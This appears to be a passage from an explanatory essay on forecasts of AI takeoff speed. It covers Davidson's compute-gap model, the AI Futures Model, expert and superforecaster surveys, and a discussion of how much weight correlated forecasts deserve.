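1. The effective compute needed to train AI that can do every cognitive task. Davidson's median was 10³⁶ arithmetic operations with the algorithms of 2020.
2. The gap between that and the requirement for AI that can do 20 per cent of the tasks. His best guess was a factor of 10,000.
3. The growth of effective compute while developers cross the gap. This depends on spending, chips and algorithms, and on how much AI itself speeds up the research.

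If growth is steady, the duration of takeoff is:

log(gap) / log(yearly growth factor)

A 10,000-fold gap in effective compute takes 5.7 years to cross if effective compute grows fivefold a year, and two years if it grows 100-fold. Davidson thought growth would probably exceed fivefold and could reach 100-fold. In his simulations, growth also accelerates as AI takes over more of the research, which shortens takeoff by a factor of about 2.5.

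The gap is the hardest input to estimate. It might be as small as a factor of ten, because human brains have about three times as many connections as chimpanzee brains, and a model three times as large takes about ten times as much computing power to train. But the gap could be enormous if AI's perfect memory and tirelessness let it do a fifth of all tasks long before it can do the rest.

Davidson ran the model many times with randomly chosen inputs and adjusted the results by judgement. Assuming that AI able to do every cognitive task arrives by 2100, he gave takeoff a 10 per cent chance of lasting less than three months, 25 per cent less than a year, 50 per cent less than three years and 80 per cent less than ten. He warned that these numbers were still in flux, especially the first. He put the chance of a takeoff of less than a year at about 15 per cent if progress was continuous, and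 the overall figure of 25 per cent is higher mostly because it allows for jumps in progress.

A lower training requirement makes takeoff faster. If the median requirement is 10³¹ operations instead of 10³⁶, Davidson's probability of a takeoff in under a year rises from 25 to 40 per cent. The AI of early 2023 could readily automate less than 1 per cent of cognitive tasks, so even the start of takeoff, at 20 per cent, was some way off. If the end of takeoff isn't far away either, the gap between the two is small. Davidson found it hard to get the model to produce a takeoff of more than ten years unless the requirement was at least 10³⁸ operations.

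The model leaves out the cost of data and energy, and it assumes that workers whose tasks AI takes over move to other tasks at once. Its results also depend heavily on who chooses the inputs. With Davidson's inputs, AI able to do every cognitive task arrived around 2040. Kokotajlo lowered the training requirement to 3 × 10²⁹, made some smaller changes, and got a singularity in mid-2028. Computing power and algorithms have since improved faster than Davidson assumed, and with newer data his model puts the date in the late 2020s or early 2030s. Faster growth also shortens takeoff, so his 25 per cent would probably be higher if he recalculated it today.

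### How much progress software alone could bring

In Forethought's *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025), Davidson and Houlden estimate how fast AI would progress after it had taken over all AI research. They give a probability of about 60 per cent that better software alone would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about 20 per cent that it would compress more than ten. They measure these years of progress at the recent rate, which includes the effect of buying more chips.

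Davidson and Houlden suggest that a million-fold gain in software efficiency could take developers from 30,000 AI researchers, each as good as a top expert and thinking 30 times as fast as a person, to 30 million superintelligent ones thinking 120 times as fast. They call their model extremely basic and put little faith in the exact numbers.

The weakest input is the estimate of how far software can improve before it reaches a limit. Davidson got his range by asking people to guess. In the comments on *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, critics said that the range was far too narrow. He agreed that the objection was fair and that a wider range would make really dramatic explosions more probable, which would mean that the 20 per cent is too low.

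Both figures are conditional on full automation of AI research. A forecaster who gives that automation an 80 per cent chance would put the smaller explosion at 48 per cent and the larger at 16 per cent. The smaller one might not amount to a takeoff, since three years is roughly the time from just before ChatGPT to GPT-5.

### The AI Futures Model

Kokotajlo, his *AI 2027* co-author Eli Lifland and colleagues released the AI Futures Model in December 2025. It measures the time from an "automated coder", an AI that could replace a leading company's whole programming staff, to superintelligence. The milestone in between is AI that matches the best human researcher in research taste, meaning skill at choosing directions and experiments and learning from the results. Superintelligence must outperform the best humans at virtually every cognitive task, by twice the margin that separates them from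 the median professional.

Research taste matters most because, once AI can do all the coding, the bottleneck becomes how much researchers learn from each experiment they can run. The model calculates whether better taste improves the next AI's taste quickly enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. If it does, each doubling of the pace of research takes less time than the last.

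In the forecast behind *AI 2027*, each doubling took about 0.7 times as long as the one before. With Lifland's median inputs, each doubling in the new model takes 1.2 times as long as the one before if only taste improves. If the first doubling takes six months, five doublings take 17 months at the old ratio and 45 at the new one. The inputs are very uncertain, though. Doublings get faster in 38 per cent of the simulations, and in 17 per cent they do so at least as sharply as in *AI 2027*. Growing chip supplies make takeoff faster than these ratios alone imply.

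Lifland's results from the model gave a 26 per cent chance of going from automated coder to superintelligence in less than a year, and 43 per cent in less than three. He raised these to 30 and 60 per cent, mainly because the model leaves out AI's help in designing and making chips. In *50* (2026), an AXRP podcast interview, he put his median at two years and his 80th percentile at ten years or slightly more. Kokotajlo adjusted his own results in the same direction, but said he trusted the model less on takeoff than on dates.

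Lifland warned against estimating the length of takeoff by subtracting one published date from another. His median dates for an automated coder and for AI that outdoes top experts were three years apart, but his median for the time between them was only 1.25 years. The two figures can differ this way when both waits might be very long. Suppose the wait for an automated coder is equally likely to be one, two or 12 years, and the wait from there to superintelligence independently has the same odds. The median for each wait is two years, but the median for their sum is 13. Subtraction would give a takeoff of 11 years, although the median takeoff is two years.

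The 2026 updates mostly changed the dates. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) added a method based on how much AI speeds up coding. Kokotajlo estimated that AI already doubled the pace of coding and that the gain, meaning the speed-up factor minus 1, was doubling every five months. He thought an automated coder would correspond to a 20-fold speed-up, so the gain would have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months. By then, his median for AI that outperforms top experts was less than two and a half years away.

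Since August, the model has included the time developers need to train a new AI with each better algorithm, which is part of Ord's generation time. This lowers the chance of a very fast takeoff. Lifland's colleague Brendan Halstead suspected that the model left out other delays of this kind, so he set a minimum takeoff length of six months in a quarter of his simulations.

Critics found faults in the forecasts behind *AI 2027*. Lifland told AXRP that a blogger called titotal had made good points about the timelines model, though he rejected titotal's view that such modelling has little value. The old model implicitly assumed that software improvements never get harder to find, and a bug exaggerated how much AI would speed up research before AI could do all the coding. The new model corrects both, but many of its inputs are still intuitive guesses.

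In August, Kokotajlo was somewhat reassured that three methods of estimating when the automated coder will arrive gave nearly the same answer. The methods use different data, but he chose the inputs for all three, and the update says its authors may have been unconsciously biased towards their existing views. One reader pointed out that his forecasts and Lifland's were not converging. Lifland agreed that this was somewhat concerning. It should concern outsiders too, because the two men share a model and see the same evidence.

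### What surveys have asked

METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute ran a pilot survey of eight experts on AI forecasting and ten superforecasters, people with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments. Respondents estimated the chance that effective compute would grow by as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median estimate was 20 per cent among the experts and 8 per cent among the superforecasters.

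The gap almost closed when both groups assumed that AI would do better than human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, with the experts' median at 20.5 per cent and the superforecasters' at 18 per cent. So the superforecasters seem to have doubted mainly that AI would become so capable in time. The two groups still disagreed about the consequences. METR also asked about extreme events, such as world energy use doubling or halving within a year, and the experts' median for each was over 18 per cent, while the superforecasters' was below 0.5 per cent.

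AI Impacts has asked AI researchers a different question. It gives them the argument that if AI does nearly all research and development, technological progress could become more than ten times as fast within five years, and asks how likely that argument is to be broadly correct. Of the 299 who answered in 2023, 9 per cent chose "quite likely" (81 to 100 per cent), 20 per cent chose "likely" (61 to 80) and 24 per cent chose about an even chance. In total, 53 per cent gave it at least a roughly even chance, compared with 54 per cent in 2022 and 51 per cent in 2016.

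These opinions about speed hardly changed, even though forecast dates moved a great deal. Stein-Perlman, Salvatier and colleagues report that the 2,778 researchers in the 2023 survey gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047, 13 years earlier than the date from the previous year's survey. But the answers depend heavily on wording, as Sarma and colleagues warn. When asked about automating every occupation instead of every task, researchers gave a date of 2116. Nobody knows how much a similar change of wording would shift the answers about an intelligence explosion.

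*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the largest current panel, whose 339 experts include highly cited scientists, economists and staff at leading AI companies. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the panel's views from April and May 2026. The median expert saw an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and if so expected it in 2050. On average, the experts gave an 11 per cent chance that AI's impact by 2040 would be comparable to the rise of humans. Neither forecast measures the speed of takeoff, because a transition that large could take one year or the full 14 years to 2040.

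In the panel's best-known result about rapid progress, the Forecasting Research Institute reported that the average expert saw a 23 per cent chance of a "rapid" scenario by 2030, in which AI does years of research in days or weeks. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) points out that the survey asked experts what percentage of the panel would choose "rapid" as the best description of progress at the end of 2030. The average answer equals the probability of the scenario if the panel is sure to be unanimous by then, but it is also compatible with a probability of zero if 23 per cent of the panel would call almost any progress rapid.

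### The forecasts side by side

| Forecaster | Date | Start | End | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano | 2018 | No starting threshold | World output doubles in one year with no four-year doubling first | 30%; later 40–50% |
| Kokotajlo | About 2021 | Not stated | Fast takeoff in the ordinary sense | 70% |
| Kokotajlo | About 2021 | No starting threshold | Same as Christiano's | 85% |
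| Davidson | 2023 | AI could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks | It could readily do all of them | Under 3 months 10%; 1 year 25%; 3 years 50%; 10 years 80% |
| Davidson | 2023 | AI could do 20% of AI research | It could do all of it | Under 1 year 10%; 3 years 30%; 10 years 70% |
| Davidson | 2023 | AI can do all cognitive tasks | Superintelligence | Probably under 1 year |
| AI researchers (AI Impacts) | 2023 | AI does nearly all research and development | Technology advances over ten times as fast within five years | Median answer: about even |
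| Greenblatt | 2025 | Before AI can do all AI research | Sudden advance worth at least two years | 10% |
| Davidson and Houlden | 2025 | AI does all AI research | Over 3 years of progress in under one; over 10 years in under one | 60%; 20% |
| METR pilot | 2025 | Any two-year period before 2029 | As much growth in effective compute as in 2018–2024 | Experts 20%; superforecasters 8% |
| Lifland | December 2025 | Automated coder | Superintelligence | Under 1 year 30%; 3 years 60% |
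| Lifland (AXRP) | 2026 | Automated coder | Superintelligence | Under 2 years 50%; about 10 years 80% |

Davidson has given three estimates on his own. He puts the chance of a takeoff in less than a year at 10 per cent, 25 per cent or more than 50 per cent, depending on which stretch of progress he is timing. The last estimate comes closest to treating takeoff as the passage from roughly human ability to far beyond it, but it assumes that people don't choose to go slower. Lifland starts timing earlier, from an AI that can replace programmers but may still be worse than people at other work. A takeoff measured from general human ability can only be shorter, so his 30 per cent is a minimum for the chance that it takes less than a year.

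Other figures look low because the questions set deadlines. Suppose a forecaster is 90 per cent sure that progress will speed up threefold as soon as AI can do all AI research, but sees only a 15 per cent chance that AI will reach that point in time for the METR pilot's deadline. Her answer to the pilot's question would be about 14 per cent, between the two groups' medians, even though she firmly expects a rapid takeoff.

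The AI Futures Model's forecasts now also make the substantial assumption that developers go as fast as is technically possible. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of AI researchers wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced AI. If there is a 20 per cent chance of a slowdown that rules out a takeoff in under a year, a 30 per cent probability of such a takeoff, conditional on no such slowdown, becomes 24 per cent overall.

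An early arrival date doesn't establish how fast takeoff will be either. In *'I was seriously wrong'*, Croxton (November 2026) reported that some experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as 2027. In the AI Futures Model, early arrival tends to go with fast takeoff, as Christiano also expected. But Kokotajlo was unsure, because if AI takes longer, there will be far more chips for the first powerful system to use.

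### How far to defer to the forecasters

People who spend years modelling an intelligence explosion probably found the idea plausible to begin with, so their average estimate is likely to be higher than that of equally able people who chose other work. Large surveys of AI researchers reduce this problem but include many people who have barely thought about takeoff. METR's eight experts had experience in AI research or in forecasting AI progress, and METR says they don't represent the field.

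The detailed forecasts also draw on one another. Kokotajlo wrote most of the explanation of the framework in Davidson's summary of his 2023 report. Davidson and Houlden used an estimate of Greenblatt's to interpret their results, and Kokotajlo partly deferred to Lifland and Greenblatt when he chose his inputs in August 2026. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports that scenarios such as *AI 2027* have gained traction among AI researchers, so even a broad survey may partly reflect the same few people's opinions.

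A standard formula shows how much this matters. If n forecasts are equally reliable and the correlation between the errors of any two is ρ, they are worth as much as this number of independent forecasts:

n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Eight forecasts with a pairwise correlation of 0.5 carry about as much information as 1.8 independent ones, and adding more forecasts with the same correlation could never raise that number above two. Nobody has measured the correlation between takeoff forecasts, but 0.5 doesn't seem too high given how closely the forecasters work together.

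The expert panel has tended to underestimate AI, which helps a little in judging its forecasts. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the best score on a set of hard programming problems to reach 14 per cent in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 scored 33 per cent shortly after the survey closed, though the set was so small that this meant solving only five problems. In spring 2026 the experts also expected AI to manage 3.4-hour software tasks with 80 per cent reliability by the end of the year. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos had reached 3.1 hours by 8 May.

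Staff at the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, did well in a public contest to forecast AI progress in 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* says about half of the contest's questions concerned performance on tests related to AI research. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that Kokotajlo came 41st out of 413 and two colleagues came 10th and 16th. It includes only staff who agreed to share their names, so these ranks may overstate how well the group did. Kokotajlo's worst result was on a test of AI research skills, where he overestimated progress. His takeoff forecast depends most on that kind of ability, but one year's scores are weak evidence about a transition nobody has seen.

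Some experts avoid giving a number. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, the report of an expert workshop in July 2025, says that participants disagreed about how likely a rapid acceleration was. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* urges governments to prepare for one but doesn't say how likely it is. Neither paper is evidence for a probability of 50 per cent.

How much weight a forecaster should give other people's numbers depends on whether she has studied the arguments behind them. If she hasn't, the published figures are the best summary of those arguments she can get. If she has, her own estimate already includes most of what the figures contain, and counting them in full would use the same arguments twice. Suppose she puts a takeoff of less than a year at 10 per cent, and people she respects put it at 30. If she gives both estimates equal weight, she gets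 20 per cent by averaging the probabilities or 18 by averaging the log odds. If she gives the others a quarter of the weight, she gets 15 or 13.
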